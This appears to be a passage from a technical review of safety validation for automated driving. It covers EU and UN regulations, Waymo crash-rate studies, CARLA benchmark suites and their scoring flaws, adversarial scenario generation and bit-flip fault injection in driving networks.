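The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles with no driver, such as robotaxis and shuttles on set routes. It gives parameters for a minimum set of traffic scenarios, including lane changes, turns across traffic and motorway entries. The manufacturer must consider those that can occur in the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to drive in. The manufacturer must also analyse that domain to derive further scenarios, which must include ordinary traffic, critical situations and failures of the vehicle's own components (the legal counterpart of fault injection).

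DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a French transport ministry document, describes the aim as covering the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations and adding new scenarios from real driving experience. A fixed list of scenarios is therefore a starting point, and much of the work is in developing the method for extending it.

A footnote in the regulation also suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. At an average of 30 mph, this is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate for 2013. But a limit per hour is looser per mile for slower vehicles. A shuttle that averages 10 mph could meet it with one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate.

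Showing this by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of continuous driving by 1,000 vehicles. Manufacturers therefore depend on simulation, and the regulation requires them to show that their simulators are credible by documenting what each one can represent, how closely its results match measurements from real vehicles, and whether it suits the purpose. A simulator with good tyre physics and crude camera images might be credible for predicting braking distances but not for testing a network that steers from images.

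### The UN's global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the same UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving in general. Two international agreements with different members govern vehicle standards, so the rules exist in two legal forms, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that participating parties to the 1958 agreement voted unanimously for the rules, and that 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add them to the 1998 agreement. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The secretary of the UN working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

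The 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of a global regulation, and must give reasons if it decides it can't. China's industry ministry is writing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements than the common text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

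The global rules require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Unlike Regulation 157, they have no formula that settles every cut-in. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's reading of the draft, notes that it sets no single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained when presenting the draft in March 2026 that it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

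Scenario coverage is part of that argument. Assessors run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Under a European Commission note on the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they can choose scenarios based on the system's features, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. They can run these tests in simulation if the simulator can represent the scenarios.

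Two weeks before the vote, a proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs added a duty to document the scope of each simulation tool and identify its limitations. The manufacturer would also have to describe how the system responds to a failure, for example by switching to a backup or withdrawing some of its functions. The wording sets no maximum violation rate for a faulty controller.

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles on the road and report critical and significant occurrences, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this as a feedback loop for regulators. In principle, it could reveal scenarios that the tests before approval did not cover.

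The rules are still changing. A new working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda, also on GlobalAutoRegs, includes the assessment of "competent and careful" driving and end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions.

### A floor that developers can train for

Rules like the cut-in formula are useful because they set a minimum that doesn't depend on a manufacturer's own idea of safe driving. In the example above, a system that starts with a 17-metre gap and still hits the steadily moving car has a serious fault, whatever its average score elsewhere. In its comments on the UN draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported performance requirements over prescriptive ones. Performance requirements let engineers use a neural controller, a conventional one or a mixture.

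But developers can also read a published rule and train a network on thousands of cut-ins just above the formula's limit, with the other car holding a steady speed as the rule specifies. The network may pass all of these tests, yet it could react badly when the other driver cuts in and then brakes, because the formula doesn't cover that. The motorway network that Prebet and colleagues retrained had a similar weakness: it passed random emergency-stop tests but failed a search for its weak points.

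Drawing fresh values for the gap, speeds and sideways movement makes it harder to memorise the test, and an assessor can do this easily in simulation. A controller that passes on the published values but fails on fresh ones from the same ranges is probably overfitted to the published ones. Fresh values can't reveal a weakness outside those ranges, though. Under the global rules, an assessor can use the manufacturer's own safety case to decide where to look, so the assessor's independence matters more than the length of the scenario list.

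The international motoring federation (FIA) takes a middle position in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, where Stefano Ammirati calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right, because failing a reasonable cut-in test is strong evidence that a car is unsafe, but a regulator can learn little from a pass about how often the car will crash.

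### Crash rates without a driver

Only road records can supply that crash rate directly, and by 2026 one company, Waymo, had driven far enough without a human driver to produce useful ones. Its cars combine several kinds of sensor with neural networks and other software, so their record describes the whole system, not a neural controller alone. They also drive mostly on city streets, while Regulation 157 concerns motorways.

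*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers. Crash counts are hard to compare because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The team therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, from all companies, only 22% met that standard.

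Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. At about four crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Allowing for chance, a count of 64 is consistent with about 49 to 82 crashes, or a reduction of 59% to 75%. The coders' judgement adds uncertainty, but they would have had to miss about 136 more crashes to erase the difference.

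IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. An average over all cities is therefore of little use for predicting how the cars would do in a new one.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were themselves hit from behind only 40% less often. The three events in Regulation 157 concern the first kind of collision. A typical cut-in test has no car following behind, so a controller can pass by braking so hard that a real follower would hit it. Testers could add a following car and count that collision as well.

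Peer-reviewed work by Kusano and colleagues, some of them Waymo employees, reached similar conclusions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that they first compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, at 96% (95% interval 87% to 99%). The reduction in crashes with a suspected serious injury was 85%, but the interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were only a couple of such crashes.

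*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. This comparison can't show whether a fleet is safer overall, because the mix would stay the same even if every type of crash became ten times as common.

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the more than 270 million driverless miles it recorded up to June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that the company produced these figures itself and corrected the human benchmark for unreported injury crashes. Without the correction, the 82% would be about 75%. The 95% is based on roughly three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, and chance variation in so small a count means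 the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

Waymo's distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their bound doesn't apply directly because Waymo changed its software over those miles. The company also says it has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Companies in the United States must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for companies that don't publish their mileage. Regulators who rely on monitoring after approval will need both crash counts and mileage.

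### Do scenario tests predict the road record?

Checking a forecast from scenario tests against crash records from the road would give the best evidence of whether passing the tests predicts safe driving. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a way to make such a forecast. The method picks 118 test cases of 15 seconds each, records whether the car passes, and gives each case a learned weight for how much real driving it represents. It then converts the results into crashes per distance driven and compares this rate with a human benchmark.

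All 118 cases together last less than half an hour. A forecast of one crash in hundreds of thousands of kilometres therefore depends almost entirely on the weights, and any error in them would directly affect the forecast. No public study seems to have made such a forecast for a driverless fleet and then compared it with the fleet's later crashes. Waymo or a regulator could do so by finalizing the forecast before the cars enter a new city and publishing the miles and crashes a year later.

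## 2024 to 2026: benchmark suites for end-to-end driving

Regulators and carmakers test whole vehicles, but researchers mostly compare driving networks on public suites of simulated routes, so that separate teams can test under the same conditions. Most of these suites run in CARLA and test end-to-end networks. The main result is a driving score out of 100 that combines rule violations with how far the car got. In mid-2026 the best published scores were about 90 on one leading suite and 40 on another, and much of that gap comes from differences in route length.

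### How the suites are built

CARLA's official leaderboard uses 100 secret routes. *TransFuser* (2022) proposed Longest6 as a substitute that researchers could run on their own computers. It takes the six longest public routes in each of six towns, for a total of 36 routes of about 1.5 km each, with as many other cars on the road as the simulator allows. Longest6 v2 is a conversion of these routes to the current version of CARLA.

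Bench2Drive (2024) has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each containing exactly one dangerous situation. It covers 44 kinds of situation with five routes each, whatever their frequency in real traffic, so the results need reweighting before they can be used to estimate how often a network would fail on the road. Short routes usually make the cause of a failure clear, but they can't show whether small errors build up over a longer drive. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) adds that the networks have already seen the test towns during training. This matters because one network's collision rate rose sevenfold in a new town in CARLA's first benchmark.

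Both suites use hand-written traffic situations, while *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes its situations from real traffic. Cameras on poles recorded more than 100 hours of video at 15 intersections in Beijing, and software tracked every road user. The team rebuilt the intersections in CARLA and chose 800 clips. In each clip, the network under test replaces one recorded vehicle.

All other road users in DriveE2E repeat their recorded movements and can't react to the tested car. Yu and colleagues chose this because simulating many reacting road users is slow and current models of them can behave erratically at busy intersections. But a recorded driver might have crossed without slowing, with another car 1.5 seconds behind. If the tested network brakes for a cyclist and falls two seconds behind the recording, the following car drives into it. A cautious network can therefore have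 more collisions than one that copies the recorded driver.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses the familiarity problem with 200 routes in 100 pairs, all in one large CARLA town. One route of each pair contains a standard CARLA situation. The other keeps the same location and traffic but changes one thing, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal, or a familiar obstacle with one the network has never seen. Some of the 17 new kinds of scenario require unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. In others the change is harmless, such as a construction cone in the next lane, and the car should drive on.

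| Suite | Size | Typical length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 | 36 routes | 1.5 km | Sustained driving in traffic |
| Bench2Drive | 220 routes | 150 m | One dangerous situation at a time |
| DriveE2E | 800 clips | One intersection | Traffic recorded on real roads |
| Fail2Drive | 100 pairs of routes | 220 m | Unfamiliar versions of known situations |

### The driving score and its distortions

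The earlier versions of CARLA's leaderboard, and the suites built on them, score a route by multiplying the percentage completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. The driving score is the average over the routes:

$$\text{driving score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed, and $p_{ij}$ is the factor for the $j$-th infraction on that route. *LangProp* (2024) lists the factors as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

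A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. A car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50, but a car that finishes after hitting one vehicle scores 60. A car that finishes after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, the same as the one that stopped halfway. A tester mainly interested in safety would be unlikely to accept this weighting.

Because the penalties multiply, the score also depends heavily on route length, even when the collision rate per kilometre stays the same. A hypothetical controller that always finishes and hits one vehicle per kilometre on average, at random moments, has an expected score of about 94 on 150-metre routes and 55 on 1.5 km routes. On CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 km according to *PlanT 2.0* (2025), its expected score is 0.7.

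On the longest routes, this controller would score about 7 if it stopped after 2.5 km of the 12.4 km, ten times its score for finishing, because each further kilometre lowers the score more through expected penalties than it raises it through progress.

*Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (2024) reports that leading planners avoided many of the difficult encounters in the CARLA leaderboard by driving far below the speed limit. Version 2 of the leaderboard therefore introduced a penalty that multiplies the driving score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. Bench2Drive's protocol removes this penalty from the driving score, reports speed separately as "efficiency", and allows more time per route.

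The choice of protocol changes the results considerably. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, report that the end-to-end network Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under CARLA's rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. In the tables they collected, two widely cited networks also switch order. VAD scores higher than UniAD under CARLA's rules (39.42 to 37.72) but lower under Bench2Drive's (42.35 to 45.81).

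The other common figure is the success rate, usually the share of routes with a perfect score, though its definition also varies. On the ordinary routes of Fail2Drive, an older network called TCP succeeded in 39.1% of runs but had an average driving score of 24.7. If every success scored 100, the average would be at least 39.1, so the driving score there must include a penalty that the success rate ignores, probably the one for slow driving.

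### Results in 2026

In *BLUE* (June 2026), Ling, Yang and colleagues reported a driving score of 90.58 and a success rate of 76.2% on Bench2Drive, averaged over three random seeds. They started from SimLingo, a network that generates a short text about the scene before each driving decision, and added a small component that skips the text when it is unlikely to help.

At this success rate, the car failed on about 52 of the 220 routes. If every successful route scored 100, the failed ones must have averaged about 60, which is what a car scores for finishing the route after hitting one vehicle. The car succeeded on 93% of the emergency-braking routes but on only half of those that required it to give way. Most networks' success rates for giving way are multiples of ten, which suggests that this group contains only ten routes, so a single route changes the rate by ten points.

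The best scores on Longest6 v2 are much lower. BLUE scored 36. A month later, *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reported 39.89 for a network trained by trial and error in 64 parallel simulators. The network succeeded on nine of the 36 routes. It scored 86.8 on Bench2Drive.

Route length alone could explain most of this difference. If a 1.5 km route worked like ten Bench2Drive routes in a row, BLUE's score of 90.58 would become $100 \times 0.9058^{10}$, or 37, close to the 36 it got. SimLingo's 85 would become 20, and Ling and colleagues measured 22. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that neither network drives much worse over the same distance on long routes than on short ones. It fails for HiP-AD, which scored 7 instead of the predicted 24. HiP-AD beats SimLingo on Bench2Drive, so choosing between them by their Bench2Drive scores would favor the network that does much worse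 on long routes.

Published scores for the same network can also disagree. On Longest6 v2, Ling and colleagues report a score of 22 for SimLingo, with 70% of the distance completed, while Shi and colleagues report 13.11, with only 20% completed. The gap is so large that the two teams probably ran or ended the routes differently. CLEAR's four-point lead over BLUE is therefore weak evidence that CLEAR drives better.

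### When the test software does the steering

Most end-to-end networks output a planned path and leave the steering to the suite's software. In *Comfortably Stuck* (October 2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's software often steers without using the network's path. It calculates one steering angle towards a point on that path about four metres ahead and another towards the next navigation point on the route. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off course. In some scenarios, the software used the second angle in more than half of all frames.

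The team switched this feature off and tested UniAD and VAD on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive that developers commonly use. UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and its successful routes from three to none, because the software had been doing much of its steering. VAD had not relied on the software in this way, and its score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49.

For comparison, they also ran a trivial controller that ignores the cameras, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the next navigation point. It scored 48.57 and succeeded on two of the ten routes. With so few routes, a five-point difference may well be chance, so the usual test could hardly distinguish either network from the trivial controller.

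The test software can also lower a network's score. In the training data, the navigation point was usually about five metres ahead of the car, but in the test it was roughly ten times as far away and jumped forward by tens of metres. When the team made the test match the training data, UniAD's score rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32.

This also affects fault tests. If a tester corrupts UniAD's planned path while the default software is steering towards the navigation point, the fault may have no effect, making the network seem more robust than it is.

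Bench2Drive's comfort rating has a similar flaw, because a stationary car always passes. The rating divides each run into one-second pieces and measures the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits. Across eight networks, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent standing still, so the networks that got stuck most often seemed the most comfortable. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected several calculation errors and rated comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

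### Familiar hazards in unfamiliar forms

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned controllers on the paired routes of Fail2Drive, with three seeds each. The average success rate was 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the matching ordinary ones. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. TransFuser++, which uses a laser scanner as well as a camera, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. The location and traffic stay the same within a pair, so the change is the most likely cause of the drop.

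The driving scores fell less, by 13% for SimLingo and 9.5% for TransFuser++. The driving score understates the weakness because a car that hits an unfamiliar obstacle and then finishes the route keeps most of its points.

A rule-based driver that gets exact object positions from the simulator succeeded on 95.3% of the new routes and 97.0% of the ordinary ones. Its rules had been extended to cover the new situations, so the result shows that the routes are drivable, but its small drop is not a benchmark for networks that have never encountered those situations. The success rate of PlanT 2.0, a learned controller, fell from 85% to 58%. It also gets exact positions, so better sensors would not have helped it.

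The worst case was a wall across the road, usually printed with a picture of a road. The four best networks all scored zero, despite nearly perfect results on the matching ordinary routes. TransFuser++ failed as well, although its laser scanner measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. On roads blocked by trucks or hay bales, TransFuser++ sometimes detected a vehicle in its way and still planned to drive on at full speed.

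### Can tests on recorded drives replace the simulator?

Running a network through a whole suite in CARLA takes many hours of computing, while an open-loop test on recorded drives is much faster. The simplest open-loop test measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's. Wang and colleagues compared this distance with closed-loop driving scores for seven networks and found no reliable relationship. UniAD's paths were the closest to the human ones, but its driving score was the second lowest.

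NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks the plan for safety instead. The network plans four seconds of driving from one recorded moment, and the software works out what would happen if the car followed that plan while everyone else moved as recorded. The score is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Failing either can reduce the score to zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress along the route.

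Wang and colleagues found eight networks with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. They were similar enough to discard weak designs early, but they disagreed on the stronger networks. SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, and came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive.

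Of the individual parts, progress correlated most strongly with the driving score (0.83) and collision avoidance least (0.45). The weaker correlation does not show that avoiding collisions matters little in closed-loop driving. All eight networks scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collision avoidance, so they differed little on it, and with eight networks a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.9. The driving score also includes progress directly, so the two should correlate.

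Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's lower ranking to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. But they took the driving scores from Bench2Drive's protocol, which excludes the slow-driving penalty, so that part of the explanation doesn't fit their data. Nobody seems to have checked whether NAVSIM predicts collisions per kilometre in a closed loop, which would be more useful to know for safety.

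### Searching for hard scenarios

The suites described so far are all fixed lists, but a tester can instead search for scenarios in which a particular controller fails. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) describes an early example, AutoFuzz. AutoFuzz starts from a logical scenario, such as a right turn behind a car that may brake for a pedestrian, and varies positions, speeds, weather and other settings. After each round of simulations, it trains a small network to predict which settings will cause a new violation, runs the most promising candidates, and adjusts the less promising ones to make a violation more likely.

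AutoFuzz counts a violation as new only if its settings differ enough from those of earlier ones. Otherwise a search could report the same crash repeatedly with cars of different colours. AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best earlier method. After the team trained a learned controller further on the violations, AutoFuzz found 75% to 100% fewer in it.

A search like this can also produce crashes that no driver could avoid, so later methods check that the crash is avoidable. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the requirements in signal temporal logic, the notation for safety rules introduced at the start. For a braking scenario, one formula requires the car ahead to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second, so that the tested car will hit it unless the tested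 car reacts. Others require that the tested car can stay clear if it responds 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes noticeable. A language model can draft these formulas from a plain-language description, and a program checks them for errors.

The software then edits a harmless traffic scene as little as possible until it meets the requirements. It changes the other car first, assuming the tested car does nothing, and then works out the tested car's response. The order and the division of roles matter because the software could otherwise avoid a collision with a braking car by moving that car further away. When Zeng and colleagues let every formula change both cars, the share of attempts that gave a valid scenario fell from 71% to 1%.

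Of 400 attempted scenarios, 284 passed validity checks that shared no code with the generator. In each valid scenario, simple braking at no more than 2 m/s² would have prevented the crash.

Running the controller on the harmless, unedited scene as well shows whether the edit caused a failure or the controller would have failed anyway. Flow Planner, a learned planner that uses the positions of other road users instead of camera images, failed in 17% of 100 generated scenarios and in 2% of the unedited versions. A failure was a collision that was the planner's fault or leaving the drivable area. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 9 to 21 percentage points.

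The failure rate depends on how hard the tester makes the scenarios, so it does not measure how often a planner would fail on real roads. Flow Planner's failure rate on the same 64 braking cases rose from 13% to 42% when the team made the car ahead brake so sharply that the tested car had to brake much harder.

### Training on the hard scenarios

Zeng and colleagues also trained another planner, Diffusion Planner, further on the generated scenarios. For comparison, they retrained one version only on its original data. The test set had 616 dangerous scenarios and 559 harmless twins, from other maps or recording periods than the training scenarios. Each figure is the average of three training runs:

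| Scenarios added in training | Failures, dangerous scenarios | Failures, harmless twins | Distance covered on twins, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Scenes before editing | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 |
| Generated scenarios | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 |
| The same, with a 1.5 s following gap | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 |
| The same gap, with harder braking | 24.2% | 1.8% | −4.2 |

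The generated scenarios lowered the failure rate by 2.8 points (interval 1.0 to 4.2). Changing the example response that the planner learned to copy, so that it kept a gap of at least 1.5 seconds, lowered the rate by another 7.3 points (5.3 to 10.1). When a competing generator used the same gap, the rate fell to 21.7%, lower than any version in the table. The planner seems to have learned mainly to keep its distance. This somewhat reduces its progress in harmless traffic, as the last column shows, which would have gone unnoticed without the twins.

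The first row is somewhat unfair to the planner retrained without added scenarios, because Zeng and colleagues chose test scenarios in which either the published planner or this retrained one had failed or come close to the other car. The true gain over the first row is therefore probably smaller than the table shows. The comparisons between planners trained on generated scenarios don't have this problem.

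### Collisions with cars the planner had detected

More training on dangerous scenes helps most if networks fail in their decisions rather than their perception. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, October 2026) tested which kind of failure occurs in DiffusionDrive, a network that plans from camera images. The test used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark with realistic images in which another vehicle is stationary ahead, comes head-on or approaches from the side. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions.

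The figure is less striking given that DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93% of all runs, including those without a collision. The team also counted a vehicle as detected if the network found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so some of the missed frames may have been important. Still, perfect detection would have prevented at most about one collision in 25. Most of the remaining danger comes from what the network does after detecting the other vehicle, as with TransFuser++ on the blocked roads.

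The team then generated 50 dangerous scenes for each of two networks, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. They built a fast stand-in from each network's planning part, so they could search for dangerous manoeuvres without producing camera images at every step. They rejected 15% of the candidates because no escape route existed. After further training on these scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and SparseDrive's fell from 28.0% to 12.2%.

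DiffusionDrive improved by only 6.7 points instead of 18.3 when it trained on the scenes made for SparseDrive. Each network has its own weak points, so a suite made from one network's failures gives a biased comparison between that network and another.

DiffusionDrive's starting collision rate of 37.5% is an average that gives equal weight to each of the three types of situation. If every run counts equally, the rate is 29%, because DiffusionDrive did much better with stationary vehicles, which made up more of the runs.

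### Rules for a fair comparison

Traffic should react to the tested car, and the tester should check that the intended encounter took place. In a left-turn test with scripted traffic, the oncoming car may be gone before a cautious network reaches the intersection, so the network passes without facing the encounter. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adjusts the other cars' speeds and routes during the run, or switches the main role to another car, so that the encounter still happens. The paper divides a cut-in into three steps, from a car in the next lane to a completed merge just ahead of the tested car. With two simple driver models that had not been used for tuning, the scripted traffic completed one step on average, and the adaptive traffic completed all three.

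With adaptive traffic, two networks no longer meet exactly the same movements. The traffic also steers toward a collision, so the tester has to check that the tested car could have avoided it. A sensible report gives the share of runs in which the encounter happened and the failure rate in those runs.

The test scenarios also have to stay out of training, so Fail2Drive forbids developers to train on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects. This allows a fair test of safety guards added to a network as well as of new networks. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested one such guard on it. Developers can still choose, from many versions of a network, the one that happens to score best on the published routes. Testing on new routes, which Fail2Drive has tools for making, would reveal this.

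Each network needs several runs with different random seeds. In tests by Ling and colleagues, SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive was 67.3%, with a spread of 2.1 points between repeated runs, or nearly five routes. Two other networks in the same table differ by only 0.4 points, less than one route, so they can't be meaningfully ranked without more runs. Extra seeds don't make up for a lack of different scenarios, though. Zeng and colleagues treat scenarios from the same recorded scene as one group when they calculate their intervals, because such scenarios tend to fail together.

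Benchmarks should report violations and progress separately. On Longest6 v2, the networks BLUE and CriticVLA scored 36 and 34. BLUE completed 84% of the distance with an average penalty factor of 0.43, and CriticVLA completed 66% with a factor of 0.55. If all the infractions had been collisions with vehicles, BLUE would have had roughly 1.7 per route and CriticVLA 1.2, but the rates per kilometre driven would be about 1.3 and 1.2, because BLUE drives further. Reporting completion, collisions per kilometre and the share of runs with a violation would show this without the need for an estimate.

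## 2024 to 2026: finding the faults that make a controller unsafe

Benchmark scores apply to a network that runs exactly as its developers trained it, but hardware errors sometimes change the network. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit from 0 to 1 in the memory where a neural controller stores its millions of weights. AVFI and DriveFI had already injected faults into driving software. DriveFI's random faults caused no hazards, while the faults it selected caused hundreds. Since 2024, researchers have looked for the harmful faults inside the network itself.

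### How a memory error changes a weight

Networks commonly store each weight as a 32-bit number. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the number's size as a power of two, and 23 hold the mantissa, which supplies its digits. The effect of a flip depends almost entirely on which bit it hits, as a weight of 0.5 shows:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
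| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In any weight smaller than 1, the highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The next layer then receives a number so large that it can outweigh all its other inputs.

There are too many possible bit flips to test them all. Learning by Cheating has 680,605,696 bits that could flip, and OpenPilot's network has 185,971,712. Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, needed 13.3 seconds of computing time to simulate each 23-second drive. At that speed, testing every single-bit fault in Learning by Cheating in one scenario on one computer would take about 290 years.

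Many computers also protect their memory with an error-correcting code. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a short block of memory and detects but cannot correct two, while three may go unnoticed. Most of the experiments on driving networks therefore flip two bits. In these experiments the network keeps driving with the damaged weight, although a real system could respond to the detected error by reloading its weights or handing over to a backup.

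### Scoring the weights

Schmedding and colleagues narrowed the search by giving each weight an importance score:

$$I = (g\,w)^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight and $g$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the network's prediction error changes as the weight changes. Their product estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero, so a high score marks a weight that the network relies on. The team calculated the scores from recordings of real driving. High-scoring weights appeared throughout both networks, but the few highest were mostly in the early layers.

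In each test run, the team flipped two bits in a single weight before the car set off along a curved road in cloudy weather. They chose 1,000 weights at random for one set of runs, and used the 500 and the 50 highest-scoring weights for two others. Each figure is a share of runs:

| System | Weights with a fault | Lane crossing | Hazard | Accident | Handover to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | None | 1% | 0% | 0% | Not available |
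| | Random | 6% | 5.9% | 5.9% | Not available |
| | Top 500 | 12% | 12% | 12% | Not available |
| | Top 50 | 14% | 14% | 14% | Not available |
| OpenPilot | None | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Random | 23.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| | Top 500 | 29.6% | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| | Top 50 | 62.5% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Learning by Cheating got into its hazards within one to two seconds of starting. A human supervisor would have had little time to react.

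Handovers to the driver probably explain OpenPilot's few accidents, but they became slightly less common as the hazard rate rose from 2.6% to 22.7%. The most common alert, which means the software can't find a workable path, appeared in 19.8% of the runs with random faults and only 4.0% of those with top-50 faults. The check behind this alert probably catches absurd outputs better than plausible wrong ones. Some hazards may also have been mild, since leaving the lane by as little as 0.1 metres can count as one.

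Even among the 50 most important weights, 86% of the faults did not harm Learning by Cheating, probably because the team picked bits at random and 23 of each weight's 32 bits are mantissa bits. In a separate test on the top 500 weights, single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips, and single flips in the mantissa. The chance of hitting at least one exponent bit follows the same order, at 100%, 59%, 44% and 0%.

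The highest exponent bit alone may explain most of the hazards from random faults. A random pair of bits includes it 6.25% of the time, and 5.9% of the random faults in Learning by Cheating led to a hazard. The team did not break down the random faults by bit, so the match could be a coincidence.

A fault can also have no effect until the car uses the damaged part of the network. Learning by Cheating ends in four branches, for following the lane, going straight, turning left and turning right. A fault in the left-turn branch made one of the five waypoints wrong, and the car turned too wide and hit a wall. The same fault would have had no effect on a route without left turns, so a test suite has to include every manoeuvre that the network has a branch for.

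### Choosing the bits and the moment

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built STAFI, a tool that chooses which weights to corrupt and which of their bits to flip. It takes the 100 highest-scoring weights in OpenPilot's network, flips one bit at a time, and uses recorded drives to measure how far each flip shifts the planned path in a harmful direction, such as further forward or further left. It keeps the bit with the largest effect, then searches for another to add. The chosen bits were mostly exponent and sign bits.

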